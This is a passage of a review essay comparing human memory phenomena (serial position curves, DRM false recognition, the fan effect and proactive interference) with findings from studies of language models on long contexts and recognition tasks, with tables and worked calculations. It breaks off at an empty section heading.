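*Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) made the effect widely known. The researchers gave each model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were the most relevant passages a search program could find that did not contain it. A response counted as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers.

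The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models were given 20 passages (about 3,000 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo), by the position of the useful passage. In the last column, the models had no passages and had to answer from what they had learned in training.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
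| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |

The well-known U-shaped accuracy curve appears mainly in GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose accuracy differed by 22 points between its best and worst positions. The difference was only 4 or 5 points for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B. LongChat's curve shows strong primacy and very little recency.

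GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse with the useful passage in tenth place than with no passages, so the 19 irrelevant ones must sometimes have led it away from answers it already knew. The height of the curve also doesn't measure how often the model found the useful passage. It may score 54%, but the last column shows that it could answer about as many questions with no passages. People in a word-list experiment can't rely on prior knowledge in this way, because knowing English doesn't tell them which words were on the list.

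Models may have learned to rely more on the top of a list because search results normally put the best ones first, but this can explain only a small part of the U-shape in accuracy. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the irrelevant passages and told the models that the order was random, accuracy fell slightly for the first position and rose slightly for the others, but the U-shape remained.

A second task used random identifiers, so outside knowledge could not help. The models received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of identifiers and had to give the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every list length and position. With 300 pairs, or about 15,000 tokens, the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that accepts longer inputs fell to 45.6% at its worst position. When the researchers put the requested identifier before the list as well as after it, the same model scored 100%. Causal masking lets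 a model use only earlier tokens as it processes each token, so a question placed only at the end cannot affect how the model processes the list. The same change made little difference to the questions about documents, where recognising the useful passage takes more than matching a string.

In this second task, LongChat did badly with 140 pairs when the right one was at the start of the list. It tended to write code for looking up the answer instead of giving the answer, so this dip doesn't reflect trouble finding the item.

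Model size mattered here too, but the smallest model showed the opposite pattern to Janik's. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 showed almost pure recency, whereas Janik's smallest model showed primacy without recency. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 showed both effects. Evidently, either effect can appear without the other, depending on the model and the task.

### Choosing from a list of options

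*Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models* (Guo and Vosoughi, 2024) uses the term "serial position effects" for a bias in choosing from a list. Guo and Vosoughi tested 13 models from the GPT, Llama 2 and T5 families on five classification tasks. In one task, the model read a customer's message to a bank and chose its purpose from 77 labels. The other four tasks had between 28 and 60 labels. The labels were in random order, so an unbiased model would choose about a third of its answers from each third of the list. They counted a primacy effect if more than 40% of answers came from the first third, and a recency effect if more than 40% came from the last.

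They also had the models summarise sets of 5, 10 or 20 short news articles in random order, and used a program to measure how closely each summary matched each article. With a similar 40% threshold, they found primacy in 73 of the 104 combinations of model and task. Recency appeared mostly in the summaries, where it was clear with 5 articles but too weak to meet the threshold with 20.

The threshold makes bias hard to detect in accurate models. Suppose a model chooses the right label 90% of the time. Since the right labels are spread evenly over the list, 30% of all its answers are correct choices from the first third. Even if all its errors also came from the first third, the total would be only 40%, which is not above the threshold. GPT-4 showed no position effect on any of the five classification tasks but did show one in its summaries. Guo and Vosoughi mention its accuracy as a possible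 reason, and the calculation above supports that explanation. The threshold can also fail to detect a U-shaped bias, as it did for one Flan-T5 model that chose labels at both ends more often than those in the middle.

A model can prefer the first option without having forgotten the others. The shares for the three parts of the list must add up to 100%, so a preference for early options lowers the curve elsewhere. On the emotion-labelling task, three models in the Llama 2 family mostly chose options from the middle of the list, which would be very odd in human recall but is less strange as a set of preferences.

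Instructions to focus on one part of the list had erratic effects. For example, telling Flan-T5 11B to focus on the last third made it choose more often from the middle. Asking models to discuss all the options before answering reduced the bias in most cases, but increased it for two models on most tasks.

Order still matters in newer models. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 favoured earlier material in all ten conditions of a test that varied the framing, wording and number of cues. This primacy effect was 0.17 nats (a unit of log-probability) in one condition and 0.88 in another, equivalent to multiplying a probability by about 1.2 and 2.4. With neutral framing, removing the cues made the effect larger.

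Whether people give more weight to early or late evidence seems to depend on whether they update their opinion as they go along or only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths looked for the same dependence in language models in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, and many of the models departed from the human pattern. So even when people and models both have a positional bias, the same change in procedure can affect it differently.

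### Perfect recognition at every position

*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* reports the main null result, that recognition accuracy did not vary with a word's position in the list. In the version revised in November 2026, GPT-4.1 studied six lists and was tested after each one on the 12 studied words mixed with 30 new ones, some of them related to the lists. It recognised every studied word, as did two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

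The researchers compare this flat line with the U-shaped curve from Roediger and McDermott's experiment, in which people remembered words 4 to 8 less well than the first and last words. But those people were recalling the words, and the model only had to recognise them.

Perfect recognition can also hide differences between positions. A model answers "old" whenever it gives "old" a higher probability than "new", which is when the log of the ratio of "old" to "new" is above zero. That log ratio might be 9 for the first word, 3 for a word in the middle and 8 for the last. The model would answer "old" for all three, so the accuracy curve would be flat even though the log ratios form a U-shape.

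The GPT-4.1 result rules out a large position effect in recognising words from short lists, but it provides very little evidence about free recall. A model that recalls a list has to select each word itself, and position could influence that selection without affecting recognition. Even equally strong evidence at every position would therefore not show whether position affects recall.

In a much longer test in the same work, on nearly a thousand studied pairs, accuracy fell from 91% in the first batch of questions to 67% in the last. The studied pairs were in random order, so the decline reflected when a question came in the test rather than where the pair had appeared in the study list. The model still recognised almost all of the studied pairs, but it accepted more and more false ones as its context filled with earlier questions and answers.

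### As the text fills the context window

By 2025, several studies had found that models were less accurate on information in the middle of long texts, usually with inputs of less than 6,000 tokens, but at least one study that used about 100,000 tokens had not. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that the effect depended on how much of the model's context window (the longest input it accepts) the text filled.

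One study tested six open models with context windows of between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, at seven input lengths from 6% of the window to all of it. A short passage, for example about the relative ages of three people, appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the input, and irrelevant text filled the rest. The models answered two yes-or-no questions about each passage. One was about a fact stated in the passage, and the other required combining two or more statements. The 400 passages came from four sets of puzzles.

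The researchers defined three measures from the accuracy at the first, middle and last positions:

primacy = first − middle

recency = last − middle

lost-in-the-middle = primacy + recency, if both are positive, and otherwise 0

For example, if accuracy is 90% at the first position, 70% in the middle and 85% at the last position, primacy is 20 points, recency is 15 and the lost-in-the-middle score is 35. If accuracy at the first position drops to 65% and the others stay the same, primacy becomes −5 and the lost-in-the-middle score falls to 0. A score of 0 can therefore mean that the model does badly at the beginning as well as in the middle.

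Averaged over the models, the lost-in-the-middle score peaked when the text took up about a quarter of the context window for reasoning questions and about 38% for factual ones. Beyond half the window, primacy fell steeply while recency held up. With a full window, Llama 3 70B did best on reasoning questions when the passage was at the end, less well when it was in the middle and worst at the beginning. The trends were similar for questions about Wikipedia pages.

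Position mainly affected whether the models found the facts. Depending on the model, accuracy on the reasoning question was 24 to 44 points higher when the model had also answered the factual question correctly. In those cases, reasoning accuracy varied much less with position, and for some models hardly at all.

An earlier benchmark, *HELMET* (2024), fits this account. It placed the relevant fact at six evenly spaced depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start.

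Liu and colleagues' data fit less well. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, with windows of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Their 20 passages took up about 72% of the first window and 18% of the second, so primacy should have been much weaker in the first. But the two curves were almost identical, with accuracies of 75.8% and 75.7% when the useful passage came first, possibly because the two versions were nearly the same network with different input limits. Primacy may depend on the length of text a model learned to handle in training, which the advertised window reflects only approximately.

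### Where the effect stands in 2026

In current models, the size of the dip depends heavily on how easily the target stands out from the surrounding text. The dip has largely disappeared for a single, simple fact in unrelated text. A Google study, *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered such questions accurately wherever the fact appeared, even when the text nearly filled its input limit. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that strong models now score near the maximum on this type of test. It also cites work that found the U-shape in questions requiring several facts, and a larger drop in languages other than English.

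The drop in accuracy in the middle can still be large when the surrounding text resembles the target. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on problems placed among other problems, in texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The other problems came with solutions in one version and without them in another. Without solutions, all five models in the first round did worse in the middle than at the end at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, by 22 to 94 percentage points. At 8,000 tokens, the drop was 14 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 76 for MiMo-v2-Flash.

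The study then tested four newer releases. When the other problems had solutions, three of the four scored within 6 points of their end-position accuracy at 64,000 tokens. With questions only, all four still had a drop in the middle. This suggests that some of the failures come from confusion about which question to answer, since an unanswered question could be mistaken for the task more easily than a solved one. Researchers would have to look at the wrong answers to tell this confusion apart from a failure to find the problem, as with the misread n-back instructions.

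The type of task can invert the curve. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy on word- and paragraph-level tasks was highest near the start and end of the document and lowest in the middle. But when models had to fill in a missing sentence, most did best in the middle. The paper attributes the sentence task result to shallow clues, such as repeated words and simple connectives, and warns against reading it as good comprehension of the middle.

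Position bias is usually weaker in larger models and when models reason before answering. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was generally more severe in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, in every language tested. When models wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, their performance became nearly uniform across positions. Reasoning doesn't always help, however. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, the drops with questions only did not follow the differences in the models' reasoning settings.

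Zehle and Aßenmacher, in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, also found that the dip in the middle and the recency bias persist in modern models. They adjusted the signals that tell a model where each token stands, without retraining it, and the model then performed better and made better use of the middle of the text.

### How close the curves come to the human one

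Janik's GPT-J curve is probably closest in shape to the human one, with clear primacy and recency on lists of a length that psychologists also use. GPT-3.5-Turbo's curve for 20 passages is also U-shaped, but accuracy was 22 points above its minimum for the first passage and 9 points above it for the last, whereas Murdock's curve for people in immediate free recall shows small primacy and large recency. The curves for nearly full context windows show recency but no primacy, and those for choices among options don't measure memory for the items.

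Longer inputs reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy mostly for passages in the middle. As the number of passages rose from 10 to 30, the long-input version's accuracy fell from 77% to 73% on the first passage and stayed at about 63% on the last, while its lowest score fell from 61% to about 50%. Janik found that GPT-J's accuracy was similarly stable at the beginning and end. In Murdock's data, too, primacy was stronger for lists of 40 words than for lists of 10.

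Other manipulations show a clearer difference between models and people. Putting the question first removed the dip entirely for random identifiers, and solving the surrounding problems nearly removed it in several recent models. Both changes make it easier to tell which part of the text the answer should come from, without shortening the time the model has to hold the item or reducing the number of items before and after it. The dips that these changes reduce are therefore mostly failures to select the right part of a text that is still available, and a U-shaped curve alone cannot distinguish such failures from forgetting.

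## False recognition of related words in prompted tests

The DRM task tests whether a language model accepts a word that is related to the words on a list but was not on it. The model should be able to avoid this error easily, because it can compare the test word with every item on the list. If it accepts "sleep" after "bed", "rest" and "tired" more often than it accepts unrelated words that were not on the list, the theme of the list has affected its answers.

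At least three research groups have run the task on prompted models, and all three used recognition tests. The models accepted between zero and about 32% of the lures, and the model with the highest rate accepted unrelated words just as often.

### GPT-4.1 and people compared

In the revised version of *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 studied eight lists of 15 words and then judged 48 test words as old or new. Of these, 24 came from the studied lists and 12 were ordinary words from four unstudied lists. The other 12 were critical lures, eight from the studied lists and four from the unstudied ones. The model took the test either immediately or after doing five sums such as 5 + 3.

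It called every studied word old. It also called 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of the non-studied words old, which the researchers describe as consistent with the human effect. The d′ formula gives a way to check this, with the lure rate in place of the hit rate:

z(0.114) − z(0.053) = −1.21 − (−1.62) ≈ 0.4

The real separation between lures and other new words may be larger, because the researchers define the false-alarm rate over all 24 non-studied words, including the lures. If the 5.3% was calculated this way, it amounts to about 1.27 "old" answers per test. The eight lures account for 0.91 of these (11.4% of 8), which leaves 0.36 for the other 16 words, a rate of about 2%. The separation would then be 0.8.

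The table compares these figures with human data from the second experiment in Roediger and McDermott's *Creating False Memories* (1995) and from *Feelings of Contrast at Test Reduce False Memory in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott Paradigm*, which reports results for 140 people. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of words called old, and the last two show differences in z.

| | Studied words | Lures | Unrelated words | Lures minus unrelated | Studied minus lures |
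|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1995, after recalling the lists | 79 | 81 | 11 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| People in 1995, after arithmetic | 65 | 72 | 11 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| The 140 people | 63 | 37 | 9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 11.4 | 5.3 or about 2 | 0.4 or 0.8 | about 3.3 |

On the lower estimate, 0.4, the theme affected GPT-4.1 much less than it affected people. *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm* reports human values of 1.32 for critical lures and 0.43 for weakly related words on a similar measure. On the higher estimate, the model comes fairly close to the 140 people.

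The last column shows a much clearer difference. The 1995 participants could not tell lures from studied words, and GPT-4.1 almost always could. The value of 3.3 uses the usual correction for a perfect hit rate, which counts 24 hits out of 24 as 24.5 out of 25. The model accepted lures about as often as the 1995 participants accepted unrelated words.

People's false memories can also be vivid. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites experiments in which participants said they remembered encountering lures as often as words they had really studied. The prompt for GPT also asked whether it "remembered" each word it called old or just knew the word had been there, but the results table in the first version of the GPT paper gives only the overall share of "old" answers.

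### How much evidence lies behind 11.4%

A single test with eight lures can only produce multiples of 12.5%, so 11.4% must be an average over several tests. The researchers do not say how many. If every test scored all eight lures, it would take at least 11 tests to get a rate that rounds to 11.4%, with ten acceptances in 88 answers. Those ten errors could be scattered over the eight lures, or the model could have accepted a single word in ten of the 11 tests, which would be little evidence of a general effect. Results for each lure would distinguish the two cases.

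Differences between lists matter in people too. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists, all built to cause false memories, and found that some did so far more often than others. A different set of eight lists could therefore give a noticeably different human rate, and perhaps a different rate for GPT.

The baseline is fragile for a similar reason. One of the 12 ordinary words from unstudied lists was "old", the last item on the list for "man". A model or a scoring program could easily confuse this word with the answer "old", and at rates this low, a single confusing word can noticeably change the baseline.

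The paper's first version reports the same rates, 0.053 and 0.114, but names the model as gpt-4-0125-preview, an early-2024 version of GPT-4. Two different models are unlikely to match to three decimal places on both rates. The figures may therefore describe the older model, which makes them weak evidence about GPT-4.1 in particular.

The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which recognised all the studied words and rejected every lure. In the first version, they describe this as "poor generalization ability", although rejecting the lures is the correct answer. They also note that repeating an identical prompt did not change these models' output, so each model's result rests on only eight lures. A model with an 11.4% chance of accepting each lure would reject all eight in 38% of tests, so these models may have the same underlying rate as GPT.

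### Twelve lists and six models

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test, described in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, an earlier version of *Strong Memory, Weak Control*. They gave each model twelve lists in its first message and then asked about one word in each of the next 168 messages. The model had to answer "Z" if the word had been on a list and "M" if not. They used 30 variants of the prompt so that the results would not depend on one wording. They did not ask for written reasoning, because the human experiments they were adapting leave little time for deliberate thought.

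The table shows the percentage of words that each model said had been on a list.

| Model | Critical lures | Unrelated words | Studied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2 | 0 | 99.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | 0 | 99.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 0 | 99.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1 | 0 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7 | 32.8 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0 | 0 | 99.7 |

Gemma 2 9B shows the clearest DRM effect of any prompted model so far. It accepted nearly all the studied words, a fifth of the lures and none of the unrelated words, so its errors cannot come from a general readiness to say that words were on the list. Even if the true acceptance rate for unrelated words were 1%, the separation between lures and unrelated words would be about 1.5, which is within the human range. Gemma still accepted far fewer lures than people did in the study that supplied the lists, where they accepted about 70%.

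Qwen2 7B accepted more lures than any other model, but it accepted unrelated words at almost the same rate. The theme of the lists therefore had no detectable effect on its answers. Without the unrelated words for comparison, it would have appeared to have the strongest false memories in the experiment.

In each family, the larger model accepted fewer lures than the smaller one. De Langis and colleagues conclude that larger models are not susceptible to human-like false reports of this kind, and suggest that language models encode information more reliably than human short-term memory does. The conclusion fits their data, although all the models date from 2024 and the lures came from only twelve lists. Reliable encoding doesn't fully explain the difference between larger and smaller models, because the smaller ones had the same lists in their contexts. Larger models presumably make better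 use of those words. The researchers compressed the larger models' weights to save memory, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because compression normally reduces accuracy.

Accuracy did not fall significantly over the course of the dialogue, whereas it did in the much longer test on studied pairs in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*. The difference may come from the length of the test or from the task, since a false pair recombines words that the model studied.

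### One list at a time

In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B an easier version of the test, in which it saw one list of 15 words and answered yes or no to whether a given word was in it. Over 24 published lists, with five runs for each, it accepted no lures. Twenty-four lures are a better sample than eight, since a model with an 11.4% chance of accepting each one would reject them all only about 5% of the time. However, the zero can only be interpreted alongside the hit rate, because a model that answered "no" to every word would also accept no lures.

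An earlier version of Qwen2.5-7B accepted about a third of all new words in the twelve-list test. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether the improvement comes from the newer model, the shorter list or the simpler answer format.

Barman and colleagues attribute the result to exact matching, since the model can check the test word against the literal text and a person has no such record. Systems without that record do falsely recognize related words. When *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) restricted two models to their recurrent state, the models accepted far more lures but still rejected nearly all matched neutral words. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reports a 58.3% false-alarm rate on lures for word embeddings.

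A false recognition rate of zero can also hide a weak effect of theme, just as perfect recognition can hide an effect of position. A model might answer "no" to both "sleep" and an unrelated word but give "yes" a much higher probability for "sleep". De Langis and colleagues built their test system to record probabilities as well as answers, but their table for the DRM task gives only accuracy.

### Lists the models may already know

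Researchers have used the DRM task in thousands of studies, according to *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, which counted more than 2,450 citations of the 1995 paper by January 2021. Many articles and textbooks print the lists together with their lures, so a model trained on large amounts of text has almost certainly learned that "sleep" is the missing word in the list that begins "bed, rest, awake".

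This knowledge could lower the rate of false recognition. A model that has learned about the list may answer "no" because "sleep" is the known lure, without checking whether the word is there. Knowing about the lure helps people less. In studies covered by the same review, warning participants in advance reduced the illusion but did not remove it.

Training data could also raise the rate of false recognition. It includes reports that people in these experiments claim to remember "sleep", and the prompt for GPT began by telling it that it was a participant in a memory experiment, so it might have given the answer typical of such participants. Articles about the task also mention "sleep" soon after the list, which could make the association stronger than it would be from ordinary language alone. Training on text about the published lists could therefore have contributed to both the zero for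 Qwen2.5-7B and the 11.4% for GPT.

Putting the lure on the list could show whether a model avoids false recognition because it knows the experiment. A model that checks the text would call "sleep" old, but one that relies on knowing the experiment would sometimes call it new, and would make this mistake more often than with other studied words.

Researchers could test for both kinds of influence with new lists. *From vector spaces to DRM lists* presents the False Memory Generator, a program that builds lists from the similarity between word vectors, and shows that these lists reproduce known effects in people. ChatGPT can also produce DRM lists. In a study Şahin co-wrote, people made more errors on the critical words of ChatGPT's lists than on other new words. The researchers also had ChatGPT create lists about climate change.

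Researchers could give a model published lists and new lists that produce the same rate of false recognition in people. If the model accepted more lures from the new lists, its knowledge of the published ones had probably helped it reject their lures. If it accepted fewer, the published lists had probably inflated the effect. Researchers would need to test people on the same lists, because a list built from a computer's word associations may produce more false recognition in a language model than in people.

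Neutral control words expose a bias towards "yes", as they did for Qwen2 7B, but they cannot show whether a model had learned a list before the test. Controls work best when the same word is a lure for one list and a control for another. For example, "sleep" can be the lure after a list about sleep and a control after a list about needles. Any tendency to accept "sleep" because it is a common word then affects both conditions equally. The test for GPT included four lures from unstudied lists ("girl", "high", "king" and "man"), but these differed from the eight lures for the studied lists.

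A more demanding comparison would use the norms for the 36 published lists to check whether the lists that mislead the most people also mislead a model most often. If they did, the model would resemble people in more than its average rate of false recognition. That resemblance could still come from shared word associations rather than similar memory processes.

### False recall remains untested

None of these three studies measures false recall, in which a subject produces the missing word unprompted, as Roediger and McDermott's participants often did. The first version of *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* calls some of its results "recall", but its models judged words the researchers supplied. Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes recall tasks but no DRM lists.

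A model that still has the list in its context would probably copy it, with few if any intrusions. With the four-entry memory store that Wang and colleagues used, it would have to work from its notes. If it had written "words about sleep" in one entry, it could easily produce "sleep" along with the real items. Some psychologists explain the human effect similarly, proposing that people store the gist of a list and later mistake the theme for one of its words. Researchers could read the model's notes to see whether "sleep" first appeared while the model was taking notes or only when it tried to recall the list.

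## Interference from shared and overwritten associations

A DRM lure is a word that was not on the studied list, but a language model can also make mistakes about words it did study, by combining them wrongly or giving an answer that used to be right. Psychologists produce the first mistake by having many facts share the same person or place, and the second by changing a fact and asking for the latest version. In both tests, the model has every fact in its context, so its errors are more likely to come from competition between facts than from lost facts.

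### The fan effect and two theories of it

In 1974, the psychologist John Anderson reported that people take longer to judge a fact when they have learned other facts about the same person or place. His participants learned sentences of this kind:

- The lawyer is in the park.
- The lawyer is in the bank.
- The doctor is in the bank.
- The artist is in the church.

The lawyer and the bank each have a fan of 2, and every other person and place has a fan of 1. People confirm "The artist is in the church" faster than "The lawyer is in the bank". The test also includes false pairs such as "The doctor is in the park", which recombine studied words, so participants have to remember which words went together.

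The fan effect helped to shape ACT-R, a theory of the mind in the form of a computer program. ACT-R gives each fact i an activation:

A(i) = B(i) + Σ W(j) × S(j,i)

S(j,i) = S − ln(fan of j)

B(i) is the fact's base activation. Each word j in the question is a cue, W(j) is its share of a fixed total of activation, and S(j,i) is the strength of its link to the fact, which is at most S. If the total is 1, two cues get half each. Leaving out B(i), the activation is S for the artist in the church, S − 0.35 for the lawyer in the park and S − 0.69 for the lawyer in the bank. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) explains that when several facts match a cue, each gets less activation from it and retrieval takes longer.

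The logarithm comes from treating activation as the log odds that a fact will be needed. If a question mentions the lawyer and n facts are about him, each fact has a 1-in-n chance of being the relevant one, and ln(1/n) is −ln(n).

Global-matching theories have no such dilution. They assume that a person compares the question with all the studied facts at once, adds up the similarities and says "old" if the total is high enough. Suppose a complete match adds 1 and a fact that shares one word with the question adds 0.05. With a fan of 1, a studied pair totals 1 and a recombined pair totals 0.1. With a fan of 20, the studied pair totals 2.9 and the recombined pair, which has 40 partial matches, totals 2.0.

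Spreading activation (the ACT-R account) predicts that a higher fan weakens the evidence for studied pairs, whereas global matching predicts that it strengthens the evidence for recombined pairs and somewhat strengthens it for studied pairs.

### Early evidence from token probabilities

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) reported an early test on language models in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*. They had no reaction times to measure, so they used the probabilities the models assigned to the words "present" and "absent" after a question about a list.

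Their closest copy of Anderson's experiment gave two models, Mistral and SOLAR, 26 facts about people in places. Each person or place appeared in up to 3 facts, and that number is its fan. When a pair was not on the list, both models gave "absent" a lower probability when the person's fan was higher. The place's fan had a weaker effect in Mistral and the opposite effect in SOLAR. For pairs on the list, fan had no significant effect.

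In another experiment, the models received a list of half the members of a category, such as birds, and judged whether a particular bird was on it. Mistral and SOLAR were less confident that a bird was absent from the list if it was a typical bird. Roberts and colleagues interpret this as a fan effect acquired in training. Four other models, including Llama 3, showed no significant effect.

The evidence is fairly weak. SOLAR's developers built it from Mistral, so the two models are not independent. Some of the unstudied pairs included people who were not on the list at all (a fan of 0), so part of the correlation may come from whether a person was listed rather than how often. Even so, fan affected the unstudied pairs and not the studied ones, which fits global matching better than spreading activation.

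### Fans from 1 to 20

*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* reports a small fan experiment and a much larger one, both with GPT-4.1. In the small experiment, the model studied 32 facts about people and places. Its accuracy was 99.1% when each person and place appeared in one fact (a fan of 1) and 91.5% when each appeared in two (a fan of 2), and its d′ fell from about 4.1 to 3.1. For people with plenty of time to answer, d′ fell from an estimated 3.9 to 2.5, based on data that Wickelgren and Corbett published in 1977.

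The larger experiment used invented names for objects and locations, so the model could not rely on ordinary associations or on published lists. It tested seven levels of fan: 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 20. Each level had its own 20 objects and 20 locations. The model studied 980 pairs in random order, ranging from 20 pairs at fan 1 to 400 at fan 20. It then judged those pairs and 980 recombined ones. The researchers did this five times with new names, which gave 9,800 judgements.

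The table shows the proportions of pairs called "old" at the lowest and highest fan, beside two human experiments that the same paper cites.

| | Fans compared | Studied pairs | Recombined pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 and 20 | .970 and .988 | .169 and .525 |
| People, Reder and Ross (1983) | 1 and 4 | no consistent decline | .09 and .22 |
| People, Wickelgren and Corbett (1977) | 1 and 2 | .98 and .90 | .03 and .07 |

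As fan increased, GPT-4.1 kept recognising the studied pairs but accepted more and more false ones. The researchers also measured the log ratio of the probabilities of "old" and "new". For recombined pairs, its average rose from about −4.7 at fan 1 to 0 at fan 20, meaning that the model on average favoured neither answer. For studied pairs it rose from about 6.6 to 8.3, whereas spreading activation predicts that it should fall.

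Global matching fits much better, but not in its simplest form. In the example above, studied and recombined pairs both gain 1.9 as the fan goes from 1 to 20, while in GPT-4.1 the recombined pairs gained far more than the studied ones. Taking the logarithm of each total would produce that imbalance, with recombined pairs gaining 3.0 and studied pairs 1.1. The researchers plan to fit both theories to the individual judgements, which would be a stricter test.

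The results only partly match those from people. False alarms rose with fan in both human experiments, but hits stayed high only in Reder and Ross's. Wickelgren and Corbett's participants also did worse on studied pairs, as spreading activation predicts. Their experiment used only fans of 1 and 2, and GPT-4.1's false alarms hardly changed between those. Another difference is that the original human effect was in speed. In an experiment by Schneider and Anderson, people with a high fan took longer to reach their best accuracy, but that accuracy was no lower.

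### How far to trust the rise in false alarms

GPT-4.1 became more biased toward calling pairs old as fan increased, which explains part of the rise in false alarms. The rates in the table give a d′ of about 2.8 at fan 1 and 2.2 at fan 20, a modest drop given that false alarms tripled. Neither d′ nor a second measure, which allows for unequal spread in the evidence for old and new pairs, fell steadily between those points.

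Accuracy fell during this long test as the context filled with questions and answers, with the false-alarm rate rising from .127 to .649 over the 1,960 questions. The researchers mixed the fan levels at random, so this drift alone cannot explain the differences between them. But the questions repeat the studied names. By the end, a fan-1 name has appeared in one studied pair and about two questions, and a fan-20 name in 20 studied pairs and about 40 questions. Some of the extra familiarity of high-fan names may therefore come from the test itself. Asking each question straight after the study list, in a fresh context, would prevent this.

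The highest fans also leave too few unstudied pairs to use as recombined pairs. Twenty objects and 20 locations make only 400 combinations, and at fan 20 the model studied all of them. At fan 12 it studied 240, leaving only 160 for the 240 recombined pairs. Some recombined pairs at these levels must therefore have taken a name from another level or repeated an earlier pair. If any repeated a studied pair, "old" was the correct answer and the false-alarm rate is too high. The levels up to fan 7 avoid this problem, and false alarms had already begun to rise at fan 3.

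Evidence from inside other models supports the idea that competing items cause the false alarms. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, studied 15 models on the n-back task, where models often wrongly answer "match" when the current letter matches one at the wrong distance. Partly erasing the identity of every earlier letter except the correct one raised d′ in 42 of 43 cases. False alarms fell from between 0.2 and 0.3 to about 0.1, while hits barely changed. Sharpening the models' attention to the correct letter hardly helped. The task differs from the fan experiment, but in both, competition affects false alarms much more than hits.

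### Longer lists and repeated facts

Experiments with the same lists of people and places also tested for the list length effect, in which memory gets worse as a list gets longer. The effect is reliable in human free recall, but in recognition it shrinks or disappears when experimenters control the delay before the test and the participants' attention. GPT-4.1's recognition accuracy declined, with some fluctuations, as the list grew from 32 facts to 40.

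*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* counts this decline as a similarity to people because human recall also declines. However, the decline differs from the results of well-controlled tests of human recognition. It may also have little to do with the study list, because every extra fact added two questions to the test.

The list strength effect is poorer memory for some items on a list when others are studied more often. People show it in free recall but usually not in recognition. GPT-4.1 showed no significant loss for the other facts when one fact appeared two or five times, which agrees with the human recognition result. This is a weak test, though, because repeating one fact out of 32 adds at most four sentences to the list.

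### When old values compete with new ones

Proactive interference occurs when old learning disturbs new learning. For example, somebody with a new phone number may keep giving out the old one. Retroactive interference is the opposite, in which new learning disturbs old. Proactive interference builds up as people study similar material and drops when the material changes to another category.

Wang and Sun (2025) turned this into a test for language models in *Unable to Forget*. The model reads a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque" and "tools: plunger", in which each category, or key, keeps receiving new values. It must then give the last value of every key. The main experiment had 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each, randomly interleaved, for up to 18,400 entries. The models had from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters and included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok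 from before May 2025.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Larger models declined more slowly, while the length of a model's context window made no significant difference. With few overwrites, most wrong answers were values from just before the last one. With more overwrites, they came from further back, and at the highest loads models increasingly gave values that had never appeared or gave no value at all.

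Telling a model to forget the earlier values of a key raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 values per key, and the wrong answers then clustered among the values just before the instruction. The researchers got better results by inserting a question about the current values and an invented answer, as if that task were over, and then continuing the stream. With this fake exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 values per key as it normally did at 30 to 45.

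*Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) proposes adding a component to the network that reduces attention to outdated entries. A tiny transformer with this component got 97% right after ten updates. The versions without it stayed below 18% at every level, even where ordinary language models do well, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

### Competition for attention

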